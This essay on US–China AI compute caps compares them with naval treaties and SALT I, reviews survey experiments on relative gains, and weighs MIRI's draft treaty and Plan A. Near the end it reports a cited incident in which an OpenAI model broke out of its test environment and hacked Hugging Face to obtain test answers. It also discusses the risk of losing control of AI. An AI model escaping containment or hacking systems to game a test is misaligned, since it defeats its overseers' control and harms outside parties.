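The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. All three leading powers then put more effort into cruisers. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927, mainly because the United States and Britain could not agree. Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its empire's shipping lanes, while the United States wanted fewer but larger ones. Neither seriously expected to fight the other, so their failure is evidence that states can quarrel over limits for reasons other than fear of attack.

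The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930. The treaty allowed Japan about 60% of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Japan's total tonnage in these smaller warships was just under 70% of the American total, almost exactly the ratio its navy had once demanded for battleships. Many Japanese officers still regarded the treaty as a humiliation. In November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed it through.

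In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Institutionalists can point out that the limits on battleships lasted 14 years without inspectors, partly because a battleship took about three years to build and was hard to hide. Neorealists can respond that Japan demanded equal limits and then left an agreement that was still saving it money.

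The prospect of an arms race without a treaty explains why Japan accepted naval limits better than why it later abandoned them, because the United States could still outbuild Japan when it left. By then, Japan's government had changed. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan had more use for a strong fleet, and the navy forced many of the treaty's supporters out of office. Naval planners also hoped to make up for having fewer ships by building better ones. They designed the giant *Yamato* battleships partly because American ships had to fit through the Panama Canal and so could not easily match them.

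Events supported Kato's forecast. In July 1940 Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the American fleet in a single act. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall to about 50% of American strength by 1943 and 30% by 1944. This expected decline was one reason Japan attacked in 1941, before the gap widened. Powell's work on rapid shifts in power describes this danger, which the treaty had held off while it lasted.

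### Unequal missile limits in SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. A treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles. The freeze covered launchers then in use or under construction, and it favoured the Soviet Union. The figures come from the official account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021):

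| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles, upper limit | 710 | 950 |

Each side could reach its limit for submarine missiles only by retiring older launchers, so the Soviet Union kept a lead of about 1.4 to 1.

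The strong form of the neorealist argument predicts that the United States would have refused the 1972 SALT agreement. President Richard Nixon signed it because the United States was ahead in much that it left out. *Special SALT Briefing Notes (1972)*, prepared in the office of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, lists about 450 American B-52 bombers against about 190 Soviet heavy bombers. American aircraft based in Europe could also reach the Soviet Union. Above all, the United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, separate warheads that can each strike a different target. This would roughly double the number of warheads on its Minuteman missiles, to about 2,100. In strategic warheads, as opposed to launchers, the United States led by about 5,700 to 2,500.

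According to the notes, officials should compare the agreement with "the situation we would face in the absence of agreement", not with an ideal one. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The agreement limited it to 62. The United States had 41 and could not launch a new type before 1978. The agreement reduced the projected Soviet lead in submarines from about 2:1 to 1.5:1 and did not affect American programmes.

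Kissinger's staff wrote the notes to win over critics, so they had a strong incentive to make the no-deal path look bad. The staff also conceded that the Soviet Union might not have meant to build more land-based missiles. In 1972 testimony published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a critic disputed the claim that the agreement was better than none and objected that its supporters were relying on the promise of better agreements later. As with compute today, the argument depended on a forecast that neither side could prove.

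Institutionalists can explain much of the outcome too. Both governments could count missile silos and submarines by satellite, and they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They also set up a joint commission to deal with disputes. The talks on MIRVs failed partly over verification. Washington proposed limits on testing and deployment, which it could observe from outside. Moscow proposed limits on production and deployment but refused the inspections that a production limit would have required.

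### The demand for equality next time

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with close ties to the military, objected that the American advantages would not last. The Soviet Union could develop MIRVs, but the agreement would stop the United States from catching up in launchers. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson argued, according to a newspaper editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

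Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration supported it. The Senate adopted it 56 to 35 on 14 September, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The House accepted the amended resolution 308 to 4. Congress had approved the unequal agreement but objected to making the inequality permanent.

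The extent of this concern is open to dispute. Pry and Hostyn (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the U.S., 1970-80*, quote Senator Sam Ervin's complaint that the agreements meant accepting "inferiority", and call it a minority view. But 56 senators voted for Jackson's amendment. According to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was also deeply concerned about the imbalance, but supported the agreement because Nixon had promised to modernise American forces. This promise was a side-payment from the president to the American military, which Grieco's formula leaves out because it treats each state as a single decision-maker.

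At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the equal numbers Jackson had wanted. Each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Moscow dropped its demand for a higher limit to offset American aircraft in Europe and British and French forces.

Equal numerical limits could still leave one side stronger. In *Vladivostok and Beyond*, Firmage and Henry (1975) warned that Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. Within the limit, the Soviet Union could increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from 1,410 to 6,700 or more. The limit of 2,400 was also close to what each side already had, so equality required few cuts. An equal compute cap would be much harder to agree on, because it would have to either cut American compute heavily or let China's expand about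 tenfold.

Senator Edmund Muskie complained in August 1972 that arms agreements had too often accelerated the race in weapons they did not cover, according to the Congressional Record. This had happened with cruisers in the 1920s, and it happened again with MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads. The limits on launchers held, but the number of warheads those launchers could carry rose steeply. By 1979 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 5,000.

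### What carries over to compute

The Washington Naval Treaty and SALT I are evidence against the claim that states always refuse agreements that would let a partner gain more. Japan accepted 60% of American tonnage, and the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union. In each case, the disadvantaged side feared a worse ratio without a deal and received, or already had, an advantage elsewhere. China could ask for similar compensation under a compute cap, such as limits on American military uses of AI or on computing in countries allied with the United States.

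However, these inequalities were much smaller than the tenfold gap with the United States that China would accept under a freeze at today's compute ratio. The ratio of American to Japanese battleship tonnage was about 1.7:1, and the Soviet lead in launchers was 1.4:1. France and Italy accepted a third of the American limit, but neither was America's main rival.

Ships and missiles, unlike AI chips, also could not be used to speed up their own improvement, so the naval powers did not need to restrict research. Weapons did improve under the old limits, but a rival usually had years to respond. The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in the mid-1970s, about five years after the United States, which would be a very long delay in AI.

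The most hopeful difference is that the United States and China share a risk of losing control of AI. Battleships posed no such risk, so the parties in 1922 had less reason to fear what they were limiting. The United States and the Soviet Union did share a fear of accidental nuclear war. In September 1971, eight months before the SALT I limits, they agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and unidentified objects on their warning systems, and to improve the hotline between their capitals. The incident channel that Trump and Xi set up in 2026 resembles that step. But the 1971 agreements did not require either side to give up weapons, so they are weak evidence that a shared danger would make a government accept an unequal limit.

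Battleships and missiles were expensive and earned nothing, so governments under pressure to cut spending had a reason to limit them. A cap on AI chips would also save money, but it would forgo the income the chips could earn, so the financial case for it is weaker.

### Agreements that never happened

Signed treaties are a biased sample of the unequal limits that states have considered. Governments negotiate in public mainly when they think a deal is possible, and proposals rejected in private leave few records. Suppose officials consider 20 unequal limits, reject 16 in private, take four to a conference and sign three. A historian who studied only the conferences would find a success rate of 75%, when the true rate was 15%. The Washington treaty and SALT I therefore probably make states look more willing to accept unequal limits than they are.

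Studies of disputes can be biased in the other direction, because scholars looking for concern about relative gains turn to famous quarrels such as the FSX and may overlook hundreds of deals in which nobody raised that concern.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is one of the few failed proposals that left plenty of records, and in some ways it resembles a compute cap more than either treaty does. The United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority. Both countries had reason to fear a nuclear arms race. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and would still have known how to make more after giving them up. The Soviet Union, which did not yet know how to make them, rejected the plan.

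Neorealists can attribute the Soviet refusal to the lead that the plan would have preserved. Institutionalists can attribute it to the inspections, which Firmage and Henry describe as too intrusive for any state to accept, though they doubt that this was the most fundamental reason the plan failed. The Soviet Union objected to both the lead and the inspections and was already working on its own bomb, so the case does not show which obstacle mattered more. It does weaken the assumption that a common danger will be enough to produce agreement when one side is far ahead.

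## Survey experiments on American attitudes to gains by China

Survey experiments can separate resentment of a rival's gains from other motives. This is hard to do with past negotiations, because a government that resented its rival's gains usually also distrusted the rival and had something of its own to lose. In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a proposed agreement, show each respondent one at random and ask how strongly they support it. If every version gives the United States the same gain and only China's gain differs, any difference in average support beyond chance is due to China's gain. People who care only about absolute gains should support all versions equally. In Grieco's terms, the researchers fix V and vary W, so they could in principle estimate k for ordinary citizens.

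### Early experiments on trade

Most of this research is about trade. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek (2022) describe an early experiment by the political scientist David Rousseau with students at four American universities and members of the public in Virginia. Rousseau asked about a trade agreement with "small economic gains by the United States but major economic gains by" Russia, China, Japan or Canada, chosen at random. Respondents were more likely to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

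Fear of attack does not explain this well, since Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads. Commercial rivalry explains it better, as it did in the FSX dispute. But the partner gained more in every version, so the experiment could not measure how much unequal gains lowered support. Rousseau's *Motivations for Choice* (2002) concluded that concern about relative gains varies with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed k.

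Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, surveyed 2,350 people from a national random sample in December 2013. Respondents read about a trade policy that would create or destroy jobs in the United States and in an unnamed partner country, then rated it on a four-point scale. Only 22% favoured the policy when one American would lose a job and 1,000 foreigners would gain one.

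If Americans gained jobs, average support was almost the same whether the partner gained jobs too or lost them (2.78 in one case and 2.74 in the other). But respondents reacted in opposite ways, so the similar averages don't show indifference to relative gains. People who saw one country's gain from trade as another's loss preferred the policy that hurt the partner. So did people who scored high on social dominance orientation, a psychological measure of how much someone values hierarchy between groups. People who scored low preferred the policy that helped both countries.

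In a later study by Mutz and Lee, summarised by Political Science Now, Americans were again indifferent to what happened to jobs in the partner country, while Canadians preferred both countries to gain. American results may therefore not apply to other publics.

Yeung and Quek offer another explanation for the apparent indifference. When the partner lost jobs, the United States gained relative to it, but Americans also had to accept harming foreigners, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

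### When China gains more

To avoid this problem, Yeung and Quek asked about a policy that would benefit both countries. In August 2018, during the first US–China trade war, they recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some respondents read that removing import limits would benefit both Americans and the citizens of another country, which was either China or unnamed. Others also read that the foreigners would gain significantly more than Americans. All respondents rated the policy from 0 to 6.

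| Partner | Support if both gain | Support if the partner gains more | Change in average | Change in share of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 | −11 points |
| Unnamed country | 4.88 | 4.59 | −0.29 | −6 points |

Support fell more than twice as far when the partner was China, but this comparison is uncertain because each group had only about 210 people. The difference between the two falls is 0.42, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.9. The fall for China is well established, but the evidence that it exceeds the fall for other countries is only suggestive.

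Respondents who opposed the policy were turning down a gain for Americans, so the results imply that about one American in nine would give up that gain because China would gain more. Average support stayed above the scale's midpoint of 3. The descriptions did not include the size of either gain, so nobody can use these answers to calculate k or how much Americans would sacrifice.

The experiment may also understate the effect. The comparison group read that both countries would gain, but not that they would gain equally, and many respondents may already have assumed that China would gain more. Pew Research Center's *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* (2025) reports a March 2025 survey in which 46% of Americans thought US–China trade benefited China more, 10% thought it benefited the United States more, and a quarter thought both benefited equally.

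Other respondents considered new import limits that would help Americans and hurt the partner. Support fell by 0.57 points for China and by 0.80 for the unnamed country when respondents read that the partner's losses would exceed American gains. If only relative gains mattered, support should have risen. In explaining their answers, respondents who read this were more likely to write that they did not want to harm foreigners, but no more likely to mention retaliation.

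These results suggest that support for a compute cap would depend partly on how politicians described it. They could emphasise China's gain by saying that a freeze at 10:1 lets China keep every chip it has, or emphasise its loss by saying that the freeze stops China from building the data centres it needs.

### Expected decline

Americans may react more strongly to the prospect of China overtaking them than to one unequal deal. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) reports parallel experiments with about 1,900 people in the United States and 2,500 in China. The surveys date from November 2020 to February 2021, though the paper was published in 2026, as *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*.

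Respondents considered a trade agreement after seeing a forecast of the two partners' economies up to 2030, or no forecast at all. They rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Average support was roughly:

| Forecast | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Own country falls behind an unnamed partner | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China overtakes the United States, and the two are the partners | 0.1 | 0.6 |

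Nguyen and colleagues describe the falls in American support as 43% and 86%. These are percentages of the average score on a scale with zero in the middle, so the larger figure does not mean that 86% of supporters changed their minds. If the same answers were numbered from 1 to 5, the larger fall would be from 3.7 to 3.1, or 16%.

The Chinese results help separate fear of decline from dislike of the partner. Chinese respondents who read that their country would overtake the United States still supported the agreement less than those who saw no forecast. They had no decline to fear, so the mention of the United States probably lowered their support. The mention of China may have done the same among Americans, but every American group that read about China also read about American decline.

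Telling respondents that their own country would pull further ahead of an unnamed partner did not significantly raise support in either country. If Americans think about compute in the same way, a president would win few supporters by saying a cap preserves the American lead, but could lose many if opponents said it lets China catch up. The second message would surprise many Americans. In a 2025 Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll, Americans rated their own country's global influence at 8.6 out of 10 and China's at 7.5.

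### Fear, fairness and rivalry

Someone who objects to larger Chinese gains may fear how China would use them, think unequal terms are unfair, or simply want Americans to stay ahead. Only the first motive closely fits the neorealist argument.

Brutger and Rathbun's *Fair Play?* (2020), published in 2021 as *Fair Share?*, used a national survey to distinguish equality, in which both sides get the same, from equity, in which each side's share matches its contribution. Americans preferred trade deals with equal concessions and benefits, especially when the benefits also matched each country's productivity. They judged fairness with a bias towards their own country, but these judgments were not just a pretext for wanting more.

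Different ideas of fairness support different compute ratios. Equality would mean 1:1. An American could argue from equity for 10:1 because American companies paid for the chips, while a Chinese negotiator could point out that China has about four times as many people. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) found that Americans who cared more about equality tended to support policies that help both sides, while those who cared more about equity tended to support policies that maximise relative gains. This is a correlation, so other differences between the two groups may explain it.

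The motives lead to different predictions about a cap:

| Motive | If the cap favours the United States | If the partner is Japan instead of China | If the cap bans military use of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of coercion | More support | Much less concern about the gap | Less concern about the gap |
| Fairness | Less support | Same concern | Same concern |
| Group rivalry | More support | Less concern, unless people see Japan as a rival | Same concern |

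Yeung and Quek's results suggest a mixture of motives. If fairness were the only one, naming China should have made no difference. Concern about China's larger gains was particularly strong among nationalists, whom Yeung and Quek identified by agreement with the statement "Everyone should support their country even when it is wrong." People with hawkish views on foreign policy reacted similarly. Both patterns fit either rivalry or fear. Support still fell by 0.58 points when Republicans were left out, so the concern was not confined to one party.

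The role of military fear is the least certain. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version about military spending in their pilot studies but dropped it to keep their groups large enough. None of these experiments included a ban on military use, though including one would be the most direct way to test whether people object to China's gains because they fear coercion.

### Polls on technology and an experiment on compute

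Attitudes to trade in consumer goods are a poor guide to attitudes to AI chips, which Americans may regard as a security matter. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that 72% of respondents would support a deal in which the United States lowers tariffs and China buys more American farm products. But 69% supported "prohibiting US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China", including 87% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats.

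Grieco would expect this contrast, since k should be higher when security is at stake. But the question's wording weakens this evidence. "Sensitive" already implies danger, and the question omits the income American companies would lose. It is also about refusing to sell to China, whereas a cap would limit American compute as well.

None of these polls or experiments varies how much compute each country could hold. An experiment might do so by describing a cap that allows the United States 100 units of compute in every version and China 10, 20 or 100. It would also have to tell respondents that inspectors can detect any cheating and that the risk of losing control of AI is the same in each version. Otherwise, respondents might oppose a larger Chinese allowance because they expected more accidents.

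The researchers could then vary the ratio expected without a deal, for example 5:1 or 20:1. People who care about relative gains should support a 10:1 cap more when the expected ratio is 5:1. If they judge the cap only against today's ratio, their answers should not change. Other versions could replace China with Japan or an unnamed country, or ban military use.

To estimate k, the researchers would need to put numbers on the gains. Suppose an agreement would be worth $400 a year to each American household. A respondent who accepts it when each Chinese household gains $600, but refuses when each gains $800, has a k between 1 and 2. By varying the offers, the researchers could estimate how k is distributed across the population. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between China and another partner as large as the one Yeung and Quek found, they would need about 630 people in each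 group, three times as many as in that study.

### From public opinion to government decisions

Survey answers have no material consequences for respondents, so someone who would give up an American gain in a survey might not do so if it meant a lower income or a greater risk of an AI disaster. Many people also have no settled view. Even on an ordinary trade agreement, 27% of Nguyen and colleagues' American respondents answered "don't know", and the averages exclude them. More people would probably give that answer if asked about compute ratios, and their eventual opinions might depend on what they heard from politicians they trusted.

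Public support for restricting technology also did not stop Washington from allowing H200 sales in January 2026. Officials listen to chipmakers and military advisers as well as voters, and they spend much more time than most citizens thinking about how China could use its gains. Their k for compute could therefore be higher than the public's, though companies that want to sell chips push policy the other way. Voters would probably matter most if a cap needed the Senate's approval, since a treaty requires two-thirds of the senators voting and opponents could campaign on the claim that the treaty helps China.

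Chinese opinion is harder to interpret, because respondents may be reluctant to criticise government policy. Their views could still matter, since Nguyen and colleagues note that Beijing consulted the public on its response to the trade war. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, 61% of Chinese and 60% of Americans favoured cooperating with the other country when possible and limiting its influence when necessary. They differed more over leadership, which two-thirds of Americans but only 48% of Chinese wanted the two countries to share. Another 41% of Chinese wanted China to be dominant. A Chinese government that accepted a permanent 10:1 ratio might therefore have to justify it to the public.

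## Two detailed proposals and whom they would favour

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would put the same limit on American and Chinese training runs but leave the United States with about ten times as many chips as China. Plan A would let both countries build far more compute, and by 2040 China would have more than half as much as the United States.

### Equal limits for unequal holders

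About 1,000 H100s could finish the largest training run the Institute's draft allows, 10^24 operations, in a month. If the United States had 10 million such chips and China had 1 million, that run would occupy 0.01% of American compute and 0.1% of Chinese compute. Both countries could easily carry it out, and under the draft, the United States' nine million extra chips would not let an American company train a bigger model than a Chinese company could.

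The limit would stop developers in both countries from repeating what they have already done, but American companies would lose more, because they have the chips to go much further.

The United States would keep some advantages. Both countries could keep running existing models, but the United States could run ten times as many copies. Its best models would probably stay ahead, because no Chinese company could legally train a rival from scratch if that took more than 10^24 operations. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could train a decisive system about ten times as fast as China.

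Scher and colleagues nevertheless admit that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would mainly give up the chance to build superintelligence first. They think that chance is not worth pursuing, because nobody knows how to control such a system and the winner would probably lose control of it. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

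They also doubt that the lead is long enough to be useful for safety. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, but they want governments to be able to halt for decades.

### How Plan A divides compute

Tom Davidson of Forethought, who commented on a draft of Plan A, reports how it divides the world's compute. The last two columns combine these shares with Davidson's estimate that total compute grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040:

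| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Compute before the deal | Compute in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | 80 | 350,000 |
| China | 8% | 20% | 8 | 200,000 |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% | 12 | 450,000 |

The ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 10:1 to 1.75:1, because American compute grows about 4,400-fold while Chinese compute grows 25,000-fold. But the American lead measured as a difference rises from 72 units to 150,000.

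Other countries gain the largest share. If all of them sided with the United States, the American bloc's compute would fall from 11.5 times China's before the deal to four times China's in 2040. If they all sided with China, the Chinese bloc would have nearly twice as much compute as the United States by 2040. Washington's position under Plan A would therefore depend much more on its allies than it does today.

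The fall in the ratio is a relative loss for the United States only if the ratio would have stayed higher without a deal. Europe 2031 expects China's share of the world's AI compute to rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. Europe 2031 measures compute by electricity use, which more than doubles China's share. Measured by computing power, the 15% would be about 6.5%, close to Plan A's starting figure of 8%. Neither forecast puts the ratio near 1.75:1 in the early 2030s, so most of the fall probably comes from the plan.

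Plan A would also make companies publish their algorithms, which would remove any American lead in algorithms. If American algorithms are three times as efficient as Chinese ones before the deal, the ratio of American to Chinese effective compute would fall from 30:1 to 1.75:1 by 2040.

### Washington's choice

An American government that expected to win a race to superintelligence would see both proposals as large relative losses. The American lead grows until about 2028 in the production forecasts, and the AI Futures Project predicts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody slows down. Under the timing rule, now is a poor time for the United States to accept a lower ratio.

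Plan A offers it large absolute gains in return, including rapid growth and a lower chance of losing control of AI. The question is whether Washington could rely on them. In Forethought's view, the plan empowers China if the deal fails, and the size of that effect depends on whether the two governments destroy the compute they have built outside their reserves:

| | Ratio of chips | American lead in methods | Ratio of effective compute |
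|---|---|---|---|
| Race with no deal | 10:1 | 3 times | 30:1 |
| Deal fails in 2040, data centres survive | 1.75:1 | None | 1.75:1 |
| Deal fails in 2040, only reserves survive | 10:1 | None | 10:1 |

The threefold lead in methods is the same assumption as before. Even the table's last row overstates the American position, because China would probably have caught up in chip technology too. Davidson thinks Chinese dominance after a breakdown would probably mean a single global dictator, but still calls the objection "far from decisive" and would like versions of the plan that do more to preserve the present balance.

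Readers raised the same worry when the plan came out. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one asked whether the pause would use up the whole American lead. A co-author replied that it would not, because by 2040 inspectors could be very confident that China had no secret project. That reply addresses cheating, but China could also catch up while complying. The reader pointed out that if everyone had to stop at the level of today's best model, Chinese companies would presumably reach that level too. If the pause then collapsed, dozens of laboratories around the world could be able to build superintelligence, instead of one or two American ones.

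In the 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lists letting other companies and countries catch up among the plan's main principles. He fears that a few chief executives, or one president, could otherwise control an army of AIs far more capable than people. Nuclear weapons are of little use in domestic politics, but superintelligence could help a president end American democracy, so on this argument an American lead is dangerous to Americans as well as to China.

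Kokotajlo's other reply concerns loss of control. He compares Plan A to nuclear arms control, in which a leading power also restrained itself to get a deal, but he thinks AI is far more dangerous to its owner than a nuclear arsenal. Warheads are very unlikely to explode by accident in their silos, whereas he thinks that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. If he is right, a larger lead mostly raises the chance that the United States builds a system that destroys it.

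An American government could accept much of this and still prefer to keep the lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending it to gain time to manage the risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Anthropic also wants to widen the lead, to 12 to 24 months by 2028. The leading country could then slow down near the dangerous point without being overtaken.

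Whether that would work depends on how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo expects it to take more than a year, and is not sure that a decade would be enough. If he is right, a six-month lead would be far too short, and even Anthropic's target might be too short. If the work took only a few months, Washington could use its lead as a safety margin and would have little reason to give it up.

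### Beijing's choice

Plan A should appeal to a Chinese government that expects to lose a race. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the group's reasoning, China would have fears similar to America's about the speed of change, and "an enforced tie would be in their favor" because China is currently behind. China would also gain access to American algorithms. It would be hard to design a cap that gave China a much better relative position and still left the United States ahead.

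The Institute's draft offers China less. China would have the same training limit as the United States and an equal place on the Executive Council that would govern the agreement. The two countries would be the Council's only initial members. The draft's export controls are aimed mainly at states that stay outside the agreement, and it suggests access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining. That might let Chinese companies use better chips for permitted purposes. But the draft tracks new chips without capping how many each country can own, so the United States could increase its lead in chips while obeying the training limit. The ban on research would make it harder for China to compensate with better methods.

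Chinese planners would therefore have good reason to worry about an American breakout. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version in which governments would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, so today's 10:1 ratio would matter much less. They chose the milder version because it keeps the benefits of existing AI and is politically easier. The stricter version would reassure China but require the United States to give up about ten times as many chips as China.

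Either proposal would also require China to open its data centres to foreigners. Friedman argues in the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control. Inspections could expose military research and limit the Communist Party's freedom of action. Beijing's apparent willingness to forgo American H200s while it builds its own chip industry fits this view.

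Chinese leaders may also not believe that there is a race to superintelligence. Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, testified to the House Select Committee on competition with China that Chinese policymakers wanted a powerful general-purpose technology to improve many industries and services, and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A government with that aim would see less danger in both an uncontrolled AI and an American lead. It would then see little value in the enforced tie, and the inspections would still be a heavy burden.

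The Institute's draft might suit such a government better than its low training limit suggests. It allows existing models and specialised AI, which cover much of what an industrial policy needs. China would lose the ability to train better general models, but so would the United States.

### Is there a deal both would sign?

Friedman's central objection is that two countries can share an interest without having a bargain that both have reason to keep. Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, and these are the terms most likely to make Washington reject it. If negotiators instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see the agreement as containment enforced by inspectors. Better monitoring can show whether a country is complying, but it cannot make either division of the gains acceptable to both sides.

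Mowshowitz relays a similar objection, that China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that made American superiority permanent, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. He thinks that if this is right, even a wise and cooperative American government probably could not agree unless it got a lot in return. He adds that many agreements have looked impossible for this reason until a crisis made both sides want them.

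Friedman is right that verification alone cannot solve the problem. This is Grieco's case of a perfectly monitored but unequal bargain. But Friedman is too quick to conclude that opposing positions on the ratio rule out a deal. In Grieco's formula, a state will accept a gap it would otherwise refuse if the shared benefit is large enough. Two governments that wanted very different ratios might still sign if each thought the alternative would probably be a disaster for both.

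Friedman's objection is stronger on how governments work. In Plan A, an alarmed president quickly reorganises a privately owned industry. Congress, the courts and the companies could all resist, and many of the people in them would not share the president's estimate of the danger. A formal treaty would also need the Senate's consent. Friedman also thinks the plan relies on each country having the other's strengths, with the United States commanding industry as China does and China being as open to auditors as the United States is.

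Kokotajlo models the cooperation he wants on the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments' staffs worked together constantly on the war, even though the governments distrusted each other and Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. He expects Plan A to involve hundreds of officials in regular contact rather than a single treaty signing.

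The comparison only partly supports him. Washington and Moscow agreed that Germany was the more urgent danger, and it was attacking one of them. Once they had defeated it, each began to worry about the other's gains, and the alliance soon broke down. Either government could doubt the danger of an uncontrolled AI until it was too late, so cooperation against it would be harder to start.

### How large is the shared danger?

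The main disagreement is therefore over how large each government thinks the shared danger is compared with the danger from its rival. An invented example shows how this estimate can decide whether the two countries sign. Suppose that:

- losing control of AI would cost each country 100 points;
- the deal would remove 70% of that danger;
- the shift in the balance would cost the United States 10 points and benefit China by 10;
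- opening its laboratories and data centres would cost China 15 points and the United States nothing.

The 70% roughly matches Kokotajlo's own estimates, in which loss of control is more likely than not in a race and the chance of total catastrophe is about 15% under Plan A. The table gives each country's payoff from signing, compared with no deal:

| Believed chance of losing control without a deal | Benefit to each from lower danger | United States | China |
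|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | −6.5, refuses | −1.5, refuses |
| 10% | 7 | −3, refuses | +2, accepts |
| 20% | 14 | +4, accepts | +9, accepts |
| 50% | 35 | +25, accepts | +30, accepts |

The terms are the same in every row. The United States accepts only if it estimates the danger at more than about 14%, and China only if its estimate is above about 7%. The two governments' estimates could also differ. If the United States estimated 20% and China 5%, China would refuse a deal that moved the balance in its favour.

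The danger from the rival matters just as much. If an American government expected to lose 20 points from the shift in the balance instead of 10, it would refuse even at a 20% risk of losing control of AI. It might expect the larger loss because it thought the deal would fail, or because it considered Chinese domination nearly as bad as extinction. Scher and colleagues see a much wider gap between the two dangers. They think humanity could probably survive wars, misuse of AI and even AI-enabled oppression, but not an AI that permanently took power from people. If losing control counted as a loss of 300 points instead of 100, the United States would accept the deal at any risk above about 5%, so the 10% risk that they call intolerable would be enough to justify it.

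A deal also has to last long enough to provide its benefits. Friedman reports that Plan A's analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If a collapse removed all the safety benefit but left the shift in the balance, the United States would accept the deal only if it put the danger above about 27%, and China only if it put the danger above about 14%. That assumption is too pessimistic, because even a few years of slower development could produce useful safety research. But the risk of collapse does explain why an American government might agree with Kokotajlo about the danger and still turn down his plan.

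Evidence about AI systems could change these estimates more easily than arguments about the ratio could. Kokotajlo points to an OpenAI model that broke out of its closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the test answers. He treats this as an early example of losing control. The incident is good evidence that a model can get past its developers' restrictions in pursuit of a goal, but a sceptical official could reply that the harm was small and that the company can fix the flaw. A more serious incident might persuade both governments of the danger, or persuade one of them that it needed to get further ahead.

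Governments that disagree now could sign an agreement that takes effect only if certain events occur. Mowshowitz quotes a proposal of this kind from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for supporters and critics of Plan A. The two sides would agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic, and would take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them appeared. People who think the danger is small would accept because they expect never to have to slow down.

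Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since AI developers have already crossed many red lines that people once considered obvious. Two rival states would find the promise even harder to keep. If the warning signs appeared when the United States was far ahead, it would have the most to lose by stopping, and China would know this when it signed.

A gradual approach would require less trust at the start. Friedman would begin with narrow, reversible steps, such as notifying each other of incidents, jointly testing for a few catastrophic capabilities, and relaxing some export controls in return for limited inspections. Scher and colleagues would also reach their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. These early steps would shift the balance very little, so even governments that put the shared danger at a few per cent could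 accept them. But the American lead in chips may grow quickly in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay would make hidden chips harder to find.
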